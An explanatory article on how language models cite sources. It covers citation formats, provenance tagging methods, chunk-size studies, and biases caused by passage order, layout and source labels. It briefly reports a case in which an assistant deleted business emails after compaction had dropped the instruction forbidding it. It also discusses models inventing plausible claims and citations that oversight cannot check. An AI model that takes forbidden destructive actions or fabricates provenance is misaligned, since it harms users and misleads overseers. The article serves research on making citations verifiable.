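When an application displays an answer as the model writes it, developers can choose between two modes. In accurate mode, the default, the model writes the whole answer and then adds the citations. In fast mode, it writes the citations along with the answer. Cohere explains that accurate mode takes slightly longer but aligns the citations better with the final text. (Its sample code for accurate mode actually selects fast mode, so a developer who copies it will get the wrong one.)

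"Accurate" here describes how well the citations fit the answer, not whether the model used the passages. Cohere claims that in fast mode citations appear "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of outside context. An observer can see only when the model writes the citation, and van Dort and Heuss's experiment gives reason to doubt that the model uses the context at that same moment.

Accurate mode resembles a method that Saxena and colleagues tested, which prompts the model to answer the question and then insert a numbered marker after each fact. With Cohere, however, the model has the passages in its context while it writes the answer, even though it adds the citations afterwards.

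An older model makes the procedure easier to follow, because its prompt template is public. Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus* is the documentation page for Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that anyone can download for non-commercial use. The template numbers the passages from zero and asks for four things in order:

1. "Relevant Documents:", followed by the numbers of the passages that bear on the question.
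2. "Cited Documents:", followed by the numbers of the passages with facts that a good answer should cite.
3. "Answer:", followed by a plain answer without citations.
4. "Grounded answer:", followed by the answer with tags around each fact that comes from a passage.

For the handbook question, the last part might begin like this:

```
You can work from home <co: 0>three days a week</co: 0>.
```

The opening and closing tags mark the words the citation covers, and 0 is the passage number. Fast mode skips the plain answer and writes the tagged one directly, which uses fewer tokens but loses some accuracy, according to Cohere Labs.

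The model matches passages to parts of the answer in the fourth step, after the plain answer is finished. It can do this by comparing the two texts, so a tag doesn't prove that the model relied on that passage when it wrote the answer in step three. The lists from the first two steps allow one mechanical check, since a tag for a passage that isn't on the "Cited Documents" list contradicts the model's plan.

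Cohere Labs trained Command R+ on this template and warns that departing from it may reduce performance. But Cohere's *Prompting Command R and R+* shows how to change it by asking for a bracketed number after each fact and leaving out the first three steps. Brackets are easier to read, but they mark only where a citation ends, so if a sentence contains two facts and ends in [0], the reader can't tell whether the citation covers both.

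### A height that neither passage contained

The example in the Command R+ documentation asks for the biggest penguin in the world and supplies two passages, one about tall penguins and one about penguin habitats. The tagged answer included this:

```
<co: 0>grows to a height of around 122 centimetres.</co: 0>
```

In *Grounding incorrect?*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called amitj pointed out that the height was not in the documents. Someone from Cohere's research group replied that the documentation had been updated. In Cohere Labs' current version, the passage about tall penguins includes the height, and the wording of the answer is unchanged.

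The original citation would have passed every check described so far. The tags were well formed and document 0 existed. It was even about the right bird. The number most likely came from the model's memory, since nothing in the prompt contained it. In the corrected example the passage does support the claim, but adding a height to a passage can't change where an earlier answer got it. (Cohere may have run the model again and got the same words, but its reply doesn't mention this.)

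A longer example in the Cohere prompting guide seems to have a similar error. The model looks up the most streamed songs of 2023 and then searches for facts about the artists. Its answer cites documents 1, 3 and 4 for Miley Cyrus's date of birth. Documents 3 and 4 are web search results, but the guide describes document 1 as the output of a program that lists the top songs and their artists. That output is unlikely to include her date of birth.

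### Forcing the model to follow the format

Rejecting a bad citation after the model has written it wastes the answer. An alternative is to restrict what the model can write in the first place. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways to get a citation consisting of a document identifier and a verbatim quotation:

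- They gave the model instructions and relied on it to follow them.
- They restricted each next token to those that fit the format, and inside a quotation to those that continued the document's text. After a failure the model started again, up to three times.
- They let the model write a quotation and then replaced it with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided the two shared enough words.

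The second method, constrained decoding, can make invented identifiers and altered quotations impossible. The third method repairs quotations that are slightly inaccurate.

The tests used two fairly small open models on general questions (ASQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from 32 fields (ExpertQA). The scores below are F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, from 0 to 100. They combine the share of its citations that were right with the share of the reference evidence it found.

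| Dataset and what was cited | Instructions only | Constrained decoding | Quotation repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, document | 33.9 | 74.6 | 81.0 |
| ASQA, quotation | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| BioASQ, document | 58.1 | 43.4 | 49.3 |
| BioASQ, quotation | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| ExpertQA, document | 56.4 | 65.8 | 53.9 |
| ExpertQA, quotation | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

With all three methods, finding the right document was easier than finding the right words in it. Enforcing the format improved Qwen's quotations on all three datasets, but the other model, Gemma-3-12B, saw its quotation score on BioASQ fall from 28.8 to about 21 with either method. A quotation can score low and still support its claim, since the model may have found a good passage that wasn't in the reference set. GPT-5.4 gave all three methods high scores for how well the quotations supported the claims. Larger models would probably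 do better, but Yeginbergen and colleagues didn't test any.

With instructions alone, the models sometimes named the right document but left out the quotation. This happened in about 13% of cases on BioASQ and 5% to 7% on the other two datasets. The models were least likely to cite anything on yes-or-no questions.

Strict formats can also prevent the system from answering. When every retry broke the format rules, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents, which happened around 40% of the time on ASQA. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, the F1 score for the answers themselves was 81.8 with instructions alone, 69.5 with repaired quotations and 63.9 with constrained decoding. The strict formats probably prevented some correct answers here. Yeginbergen and colleagues instead attribute the higher score with instructions alone to missing citations and don't count it as better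 performance, but leaving out a citation can't turn a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question into a correct one.

### How large a citable unit should be

The size of the citable unit has been tested better than the form of the identifier. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the same documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four open models to answer questions with citations to the chunks. The models saw the complete document every time, so only the boundaries and labels changed. They produced 60,976 statements in response to 585 questions.

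Another model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained something relevant to the statement. Recall was 1 if the cited chunks together fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly supported it and 0 if they didn't. The F1 score combined the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger chunks bring in more text, so Wang and colleagues only compared statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

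These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Sentences cited in total | F1 with the smallest chunks | F1 with the best chunk size |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1 sentence) | 0.687 (4 sentences) |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1 sentence) | 0.667 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2 sentences) | 0.677 (4 sentences) |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (4 sentences) | 0.688 (32 sentences) |

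In the 16 comparisons of this kind across the four models, the smallest chunks were never best, and chunks of four to eight sentences were best in 12. Answer accuracy hardly depended on chunk size, changing by between -2.3% and +4.4% from single sentences to the size with the best citations.

One reason for the pattern is that a sentence often makes no sense without its neighbours. If one sentence introduces a person by name and the next begins with "He", a citation to either alone may not support a claim about that person. Very large chunks have a different drawback, which Wang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant text that distracts the model.

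However, part of the gain comes from the scoring. A chunk counts towards precision if any sentence in it is relevant, so a chunk of eight sentences is more likely to count than a chunk of one. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which doesn't have this bias, fell again at the largest sizes. That explains the decline for very large chunks, but the bias could still inflate the improvement from small chunks to medium ones. Recall peaked at medium sizes in the two largest models' results for 16 to 31 cited sentences, so the improvement is probably real, but smaller than the F1 scores indicate.

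Another problem is that statements matched by the amount of text they cite may not be equally hard to support. In the third row of the table, the winning statements each cited a single chunk of eight sentences, while those with the smallest chunks cited about ten separate sentences. A claim that draws on ten places in a document may be harder to support than one that rests on a single paragraph.

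A second test by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem. They used half the questions to choose the best chunk size for each of four task types, then applied those sizes to the other half. This raised F1 by 16% to 30% compared with single sentences, depending on the model. This estimate is more useful to a developer, though it still includes the bias in precision. The best size also depended on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B at 16 to 31 cited sentences, it was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and four for questions that combine facts from different places.

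These results fit OpenAI's preference for blocks. They are less of a problem for Anthropic's use of sentences than they might seem, because Claude can join consecutive sentences into one citation and the study didn't test Claude. Cohere's 300-word limit is perhaps 15 sentences, towards the upper end of what worked well.

Developers usually choose small units to make citations easier to check, but the study also casts some doubt on whether this works. In the range of 8 to 15 cited sentences, models restricted to single sentences cited about nine per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. Wang and colleagues also labelled 200 statements by hand. With chunks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge a claim. With chunks of 16 or more, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. They present this as an impression because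 they didn't measure how quickly or accurately people check citations of different sizes.

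## Sentence-level provenance records and labels for tool results

Even when a citation points to exactly the right sentence, the reader still has to work out how the claim follows from it. The claim may repeat the sentence, shorten it or draw a conclusion from it, and a conclusion needs more checking than a copy. Some recent systems therefore train the model to label each sentence of its answer with both the location and the kind of its support.

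### Quotation, compression and inference

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to write a tag after every factual sentence. A tag holds one or more triples, each made up of a document identifier, a sentence identifier and a relation. The relation is quotation if the answer copies the source sentence or nearly so, compression if it condenses one or more source sentences, and inference if it states a conclusion that follows from them. With documents and sentences numbered from zero, tags for the staff handbook could look like this:

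```
Staff may work from home three days a week.
[PROVE: ("0","0","Quotation")]

Staff get three days a week at home, or more if a manager agrees.
[PROVE: ("0","0","Compression"), ("0","1","Compression")]

Without a manager's approval, staff must come in two days a week.
[PROVE: ("0","0","Inference"), ("0","1","Inference")]
```

The last sentence is true only if the company has a five-day week, which the handbook doesn't mention. GenProve's rules allow reasonable common-sense steps like this one, so a reader who sees the label "Inference" should look for an unstated assumption.

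To train the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from existing long answers and their source documents. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators screened the results. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether each relation was right. The dataset has 12,540 examples for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing. Answers average about four tags, with about two triples per tag.

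GPT-4o labelled the answers after they were written, so the labels record which sentences support an answer, and these may differ from the sentences used to write it. The trained model writes its tags along with its answer, but it learned to do so from tags added afterwards.

Training started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the labelled answers. The second stage used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score had two parts, with weights α and β:

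```
reward = α × content similarity + β × provenance F1
```

Content similarity compares the wording of each generated sentence with the closest sentence in the reference answer. Provenance F1 compares their triples, and a triple counts only if the document, the sentence and the relation all match. Suppose the reference labels both handbook sentences as compression, and the model labels the first as quotation and the second as compression. The model got half of its triples right and found half of the reference triples, so its F1 is 50%, even though it cited the right sentences.

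Wei and colleagues compared the trained model with 14 others, which got only instructions and one example. The table shows five of the 15. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and the other columns are average ratings from 0 to 5 by three people on a sample of 200 test questions.

| Model | Provenance F1 | Provenance overall | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
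| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.90 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.23 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 2.63 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve had the highest F1, followed by GLM-4.5. But GenProve had trained on thousands of examples that follow ReFInE's labelling conventions, and F1 depends heavily on matching those conventions. GPT-5's F1 is less than half of Gemini's, yet people rated the two models' provenance almost equally. GPT-5 also did unusually well on compression, so it may have used the compression label for many sentences that are labelled as quotation in ReFInE.

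Most of GenProve's citation F1 came from its first training stage, imitation, which reached 50.5 on its own. Reinforcement learning added less than a point, although it raised a judge model's average rating from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. When Wei and colleagues removed content similarity from the reward, F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers.

The largest differences in the table are between quotation and inference. Wei and colleagues call this a "reasoning gap", but their rating rules make it look larger than it is. If the reference contains an inference and the model's answer has no triple with that label, the model gets zero for inference. A model that cites the right sentences for a conclusion but labels it a compression therefore gets the same inference score as one that cites nothing. GenProve usually cites the right documents, and its F1 rises to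 92.4 when only the cited documents count. Most of its errors are in the choice of sentence or relation.

### Copying from a tool result

Agents that use tools need similar records because much of their evidence comes from searches, calculations and other tool calls. A log usually lists these calls and the final answer without connecting them. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to connect them when it answers questions about images. For each sentence of its answer, the model names a tool call, copies part of that tool's result and labels the sentence with one of GenProve's three relations.

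The training examples came from 23,655 recorded tool sessions, of which 14,183 remained after filtering. A model wrote the example answers and their records, and the source text had to match part of the tool's result character by character. The model had the correct answer when it wrote them, so these records too were fitted to an answer after the fact. But one filter tested whether the answer depended on the cited evidence, as well as whether the evidence supported it. It removed a cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if the answer and its provenance stayed the same. This made it more likely that the cited evidence mattered in the training examples, but Yu and colleagues didn't run the same test on the trained model's answers.

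The reward for reinforcement learning was strict:

```
reward = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × share of tool calls cited)
```

"Correct" and "traceable" are each 0 or 1, so one bad record cancels the reward for a correct answer. The last part discourages tool calls that no sentence cites.

After this training, the model answered 78.2% of the test questions correctly using 3,486 tool calls, and 93.6% of its answers had records that passed every check. The same base model, trained to use tools without writing records, answered 70.9% correctly using 4,949 tool calls. The 93.6% depends on the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked whether each tool call existed, whether the source text came from that call and whether the relation made sense. The model had been rewarded during training for meeting these same three criteria.

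The published prompts also number tool calls in two different ways. The prompt for writing examples counts all steps, so a web search in step three is GoogleSearch_3. The judge's prompt counts the calls to each tool separately, so the same search is GoogleSearch_1 if it is the first web search. A developer who copied both prompts would see correct records fail the judge's check.

### What string matching can check

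The rule about exact copying makes part of a record checkable without a judge. The prompt for TRACER's examples mentions a question about how many years an author lived. For an invented novelist, the record might be:

```
tool result:   Nora Velt (12 March 1901 – 4 May 1956) was a novelist.

answer:        Nora Velt lived for 55 years.
tool call:     GoogleSearch_2
source text:   Nora Velt (12 March 1901 – 4 May 1956) was a novelist.
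relation:      Inference
```

Software can look up GoogleSearch_2 in the log and confirm that its result contains the source text. This catches an invented tool call, a made-up quotation or an altered date. If the relation were quotation, software could also compare the answer with the source text, since the two should share nearly all their words.

The number 55 does not appear in the source. If the model had written 45, the tool call would still exist and the source text would still match. A rule that every number in the answer must appear in the source would reject both 45 and 55.

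Subtracting 1901 from 1956 gives the correct answer, 55, only because Velt died after her birthday that year. If she had died on 4 February, she would have been 54. The prompt requires the model to copy the key facts for an inference, "such as years/numbers", but here the years alone aren't enough to check the answer.

The agent could instead do the subtraction with a calculator and quote the result in its answer. Software would still have to check where the calculator's inputs came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance records, recommends storing each tool's arguments and result along with the later steps that used them. Software could then match 1901 and 1956 to the search result, but the match wouldn't show whether subtraction was the right operation. In TRACER's dataset, 23% of the records are inferences, and about a quarter of those rely on a calculator.

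Looser matching doesn't solve the problem. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that accepts a claim if at least half of its words occur in the source, ignoring one-letter words. Under this rule, "Nora Velt lived for 55 years" fails because only two of its six words are in the source, while "Nora Velt was not a novelist" passes with four out of five. In the team's own test, software rejected all 144 records with a tampered quotation, position or other structural fault, but the word rule accepted all 16 claims that matched a source's words but weren't supported by it. Hu and colleagues expected this, and they report whether a record is intact separately from whether its source supports the claim.

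### Labels that pass through summaries and memory

An agent that works for many turns eventually has more history than fits in its prompt. Software then often replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction, and the agent may also save notes to memory for later sessions. *MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) calls this kind of rewriting "provenance-erasing" because the model later sees the new text and not the original. The paper's memory system returns the original dialogue instead.

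*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured how much information about sourcing a summary can lose, using 100 invented claims, each repeated on several web pages that all went back to one unreliable source. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o marked 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3.

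The label has to be explicit, though. In another test, Jiao and colleagues gave a weaker model the full list of which page cited which, and it still presented 22 of 30 claims as established. When they told it the source was weak, it presented none as established. If an agent passes on only source identifiers, the next model may therefore be unable to work out that a source is weak.

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside an agent and labels each sentence the agent writes, including those in summaries and memory notes. Each label has a type, a value and a confidence. The seven types are system prompt, user prompt, web content, tool result, earlier context, memory and the model itself. The value names the particular source, such as a web address or a file.

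To label a sentence, the system first finds the stretch of text in each input document that best matches it. It then compares the meaning of the sentence with the meaning of each stretch, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and picks the closest. The sentence inherits the labels of that stretch, with lower confidence:

```
new confidence = inherited confidence × similarity
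model's share  = 1 - sum of the new confidences
```

If a sentence in a summary has a similarity of 0.8 to a web page, it is attributed 80% to the web page and 20% to the model. If a later answer has a similarity of 0.9 to that sentence, it inherits 72% from the web page and 18% from the model, and the remaining 10% is also attributed to the model. The web address is kept through both steps, with a confidence that falls as the wording moves away from the original.

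These percentages measure only similarity, so they can misstate where the content came from. If a model recalls a fact from training in the same words as block1, LMLineage attributes all of it to block1. It would also attribute part of the fact to the model if the model took it from block1 but rephrased it heavily.

The system's accuracy is also modest. Hou and colleagues tested it on answers to ten questions in Chinese, checking its output against 71 labelled sentences. It identified the right source type for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote the answers, with only three types to choose from (user prompt, web and model). In longer sessions of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was 55% to 63%. The system's confidence scores were off by about 45 percentage points on average, and Hou and colleagues concede that the scores don't indicate which source a sentence came from.

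One planned use is to find documents the agent no longer uses, so that software can shorten them and keep the rest. In ten test sessions, the system found only 30% of the outdated documents but never flagged one still in use. This is the safer kind of error, because missing an outdated document wastes some space, while deleting an instruction that still applies could be dangerous. Hou and colleagues mention a publicly reported case in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to.

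### Who should write the record

In GenProve and TRACER, the model writes the record of its own sources. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that nobody can verify a model's honesty from its text alone. They imagine asking what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't, but a model that sees only the question has to behave the same way in both cases.

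Retrieved documents make it possible to distinguish the cases, but Mason and Anand find a second problem in training. When a supervisor can't practically check an answer, the true answer and a plausible invention get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the truth. A citation doesn't help if it is only generated text, because the model can invent that too. They therefore propose "provenance binding", in which each claim has a structured link to a source that others can check independently. For a tool result, the link would include which tool supplied the information and when.

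A structured format doesn't guarantee accurate provenance. TRACER's records are structured, but the model fills in every field, and Mason and Anand admit that a system could still return false provenance. Their experiment tested little of the idea. For questions about citations, a lookup checked whether the cited source existed. Adding this lookup to their main method raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when the system could verify 30% of answers, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when it could verify only 10%. In a RAG system, checking that block1 exists is easier than checking that it supports the claim citing it.

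In the stronger version of the proposal, the surrounding software should write as much of the record as possible. It can record exactly which passages it put in the prompt, which tools it ran and what they returned. It has to save this at the time because running a model again may produce a different answer, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out. Hu and colleagues' software adds a digital fingerprint that ties each claim to its source and to the steps before it. It detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in parts of other records. This protection depends on the recording software not falsifying records, and the company that runs the system still decides how much of the record outsiders can see.

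But even a perfect log shows only what the model received. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was in the context, it supports the claim, and it had a causal effect on the answer. The log proves the first and preserves the text needed to check the second, but it contains no evidence about the third.

A log is more useful for ruling sources out, as with the penguin's height, which neither passage contained. It doesn't show which passage supports a particular sentence, so the model or another program still has to propose that link. Anthropic's citation feature divides the work sensibly, since the model picks the passage and software copies it.

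### What researchers did with the links

Detailed links are worth the effort only if people use them. In the PaperTrail study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two language-model drafts, each about 300 words long, about papers on Mars exploration. The researchers could ask a chatbot about the papers. Its answers included links between claims and evidence for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other.

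| Average score | Source citations | Claim-to-evidence links |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. With ordinary citations, researchers who trusted the model more also changed less of the draft (a correlation of 0.57). With the detailed links, this correlation almost disappeared (0.06).

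Time pressure probably explains part of the result. The researchers had about 20 minutes per draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of them complained about time, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another found the screen too cluttered for a small laptop.

The reliance score has its own problem because it measures only how much of the draft's wording survived. Someone who checks a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong gets the same score as someone who never checks it. One participant changed nothing but asked the chatbot questions to verify its accuracy. The links were also attached to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft, so participants had to ask about a sentence in the draft before they could check it. A better test would put the links in the draft, plant known errors in it and count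 how many the researchers correct.

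## How order, layout and source names affect what gets cited

A search often returns several passages that support the same claim. If the staff handbook and an intranet page both allow staff to work from home three days a week, a citation to either would pass a check for support. Which one the model cites then depends on other factors, such as the order of the passages, their layout or the names in their labels.

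### Competing pages in real searches

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested order and layout under fairly realistic conditions. An agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions on subjects such as travel, health and cooking. It wrote its own search queries, and each search returned five pages. Selvam and Ghosh stored every session so that they could change one detail and have the model write the final answer again with everything else the same.

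Before the searches, the researchers had listed the facts that a good answer to each question needed. Another model, Grok 4.3, checked the text of each page against this list without seeing the page's title, address or position, or the agent's answer. It had to copy a supporting quotation, and software then searched the page for that quotation. Two pages formed a competing pair if they came from the same search and supported the same fact. In one pair, both pages came from the US State Department's travel site and explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip.

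Selvam and Ghosh kept at most one pair per question, without looking at what the agent had cited, and ended up with 113. A manual check confirmed 103 of them. In the other ten, the two quotations usually shared a topic but did not state the same fact.

Selvam and Ghosh used an arbitrary rule to pick one page in each pair as the target. Grok rewrote the target twice, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same and the lengths similar. Selvam and Ghosh also swapped the positions of the two pages in the search results. The two layouts and two orders gave four versions of each session, and GPT-5.4 wrote one answer for each version.

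They measured whether the answer cited the target at all, how many times it did so, and what share of the pair's citations the target received. The first two measures gave these results:

| Change to the target | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured text instead of prose | Cited at all | +4.5 points | -1.4 to +10.4 |
| Structured text instead of prose | Citations per answer | +0.50 | +0.20 to +0.84 |
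| Above the other page instead of below | Cited at all | +7.9 points | +1.1 to +14.9 |
| The same swap in 56 new pairs, original text | Cited at all | 0.0 points | -5.4 to +5.4 |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether the target got cited at all, and the effect of layout on it is inconclusive. The extra half a citation per answer was one of 16 secondary results, but it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The competing page lost almost no citations, and the total per answer did not reliably change. In the passport example, the model cited the target three or four times when it was structured text and not at all when it was prose, and it cited the other page every time.

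The two rewrites also differed in wording, so layout may not explain the whole difference. To test layout alone, Selvam and Ghosh used software to put each sentence of the prose version on its own list row without changing any words. Across all pairs, this raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points. But in a subset for which they generated the answers twice, the effect was negative both times, so adding bullet points is evidently not a reliable way to get cited.

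Position had a smaller effect than ordinary usage data would suggest. In the original sessions, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Most of this gap probably exists because search engines put better pages first. When the pages were swapped, the effect of position was 7.9 points, which was not significant after the correction, and it was zero in the new pairs. Position did affect the third measure, the target's share of the pair's citations. With structured text, this share was 48.4% when the target was in the higher position and 37.9% when it was in the lower one. But this comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out questions where the model cited neither page in one of the orders.

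Selvam and Ghosh also measured how much citations vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 answered again from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite the target changed. Comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it therefore proves little about a single page.

### Why tests with two documents give larger effects

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) found a much larger effect of position in *What Gets Cited*. They gave six models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, with invented brand and publisher names, and recorded which version the model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, they varied 18 features. In their results, an odds ratio of 5 means that the models cited the expected winner first five times as often as the other version.

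| Expected winner and its rival | Odds ratio, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Relevant products or unrelated ones | 221 to over 10,000 |
| First in the list or second | 1,795 to over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or dated 2019 | 14.4 to over 10,000 |
| Price included or left out | 6.26 to over 10,000 |
| Organised sections or dense paragraphs | 0.78 to 1.68 |

The paper reports odds ratios above 100 for the top four factors in all six models, but its own figures for dates and prices contradict this. Relevance and position still clearly had very large effects, and formatting had almost none.

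The relevance result doesn't apply to a choice between two supporting passages, because a review of unrelated products supports nothing in the answer. Selvam and Ghosh excluded such pages from the start.

The position result is relevant, but the test made position unusually important. The two reviews were nearly identical, and about 86% of answers cited only one address. A model that needs one citation and has two equivalent sources can simply cite the first. By contrast, answers in *CITECHOICE* typically had 29 citations to six pages, so there was room to cite both members of a pair. The outcome measure also favours the first document, because a model that works through its sources in order will cite the first one first, even if it later cites the second just as often.

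The same outcome measure can't detect additional citations, and Selvam and Ghosh found that layout affected those. They also recorded which source in the pair the model cited first, but the effect of layout on that was not statistically significant after correction. The two studies therefore disagree less about formatting than they first appear to, because neither shows that it reliably gets a source into an answer.

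In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave two small models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the sources through all eight positions. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers in every position. Bias towards early sources therefore varies by model, so a developer has to test the model in question.

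### Labels for authors, publishers and dates

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested labels that described each retrieved passage as written by a human or by a language model. Each question came with a set of passages, one of which contained the answer. In the version below, humans had written all the passages, and the answer passage carried one label while all the others carried the opposite one. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant.

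| Model | Precision, answer labelled human | Precision, answer labelled LLM | Correct answers, labelled human | Correct answers, labelled LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

The label changed the citations much more than it changed the answers. A developer who tested only the answers would have missed most of the effect. The models tested are now old, and the strongest was the least affected.

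Experiments with newer models mostly test which item a model recommends, which is related to citing but not the same. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents chose between products, hotels or papers from the web. The researchers first identified which websites each agent favoured when the items met the user's requirements equally well. They then kept two items' titles and descriptions fixed and swapped their website names. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 points more often under a favoured website than under an avoided one, and for Llama 4 Maverick the difference was 65 points. The effect was smaller for papers, at 9 to 21 points.

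In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers. They kept titles and abstracts the same but swapped the author names, venues and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers. This changed 39.2% of the recommendations, with rates ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

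Jinadu and colleagues attribute every change to the swap, but they ran the models on default settings, under which answers usually vary from one run to the next. The 39.2% therefore includes changes that would have happened anyway, and the 15% in *CITECHOICE* suggests that these could be substantial. The prominent papers' share of recommendations fell from 52.1% to 32.5% once they carried the details of less prominent ones, which is better evidence of a real effect because chance variation alone would not produce such a consistent shift. But only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher authority score, so the models were not simply following prestige.

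Chen and Koudas subtracted chance variation. They had models rank five products, each with a description and a review excerpt, and hid or revealed the names of brands and publishers. For GPT-5.4 nano, revealing the reviews' publishers changed the rankings 1.3 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did, and for Gemini, 1.6 times as much. Brand names evidently mattered more, since revealing them changed the rankings 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.3 times as much for Gemini.

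Even made-up dates can affect how models rank passages. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them by relevance. All seven moved newer-dated passages up the ranking. When Llama 3 8B compared passages in pairs, the dates reversed more than a quarter of its preferences.

### When a preference for a source is reasonable

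Source labels give a model useful evidence about what to cite, so a model that ignored them all would often make worse choices. When two passages conflict and nothing else distinguishes them, the one from the more reliable publisher is more likely to be right. Even when they agree, citing the original source, such as a handbook, helps the reader more than citing a page that repeats it. A recent date is a good reason to prefer one price list to another because prices change, but it is a poor reason to prefer one account of the French Revolution.

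In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had models choose between papers with equivalent content but different venue names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This preference looks more like a sensible judgement about the journal's expertise than a blind preference for a famous name.

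Other preferences that Khan and colleagues found can't be judgements of reliability, because they depended on how the same fact was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name and in 53% when it gave the service's handle on X. Models also often treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave the number of years or the founding date.

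Schuster and colleagues found both reasonable and unreasonable source preferences in their study of conflicting tables. Most models slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject, which is reasonable for local facts. Most also slightly favoured women over men and older people over younger ones, although gender and age are not good reasons to believe someone about a fact such as a building's height.

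Labels are most clearly at fault when they outweigh better evidence in the text. In the experiment by Abolghasemi and colleagues, only one passage contained the answer, so any citation that a label drew to another passage was wrong. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items in which the worse item met all but one of the requirements that the better one met. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the typical agent that chose just one of them took the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it took the worse item 2% of the time.

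One explanation is that agents use the website to fill in missing information. Song and colleagues noticed agents choosing a product with no listed price because its shop was usually cheap. That's a reasonable guess, but it should no longer affect the choice once the price is known. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, Tulu 3 8B chose the favoured shop 28 points less often. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, although other differences between the products may explain part of the remaining preference.

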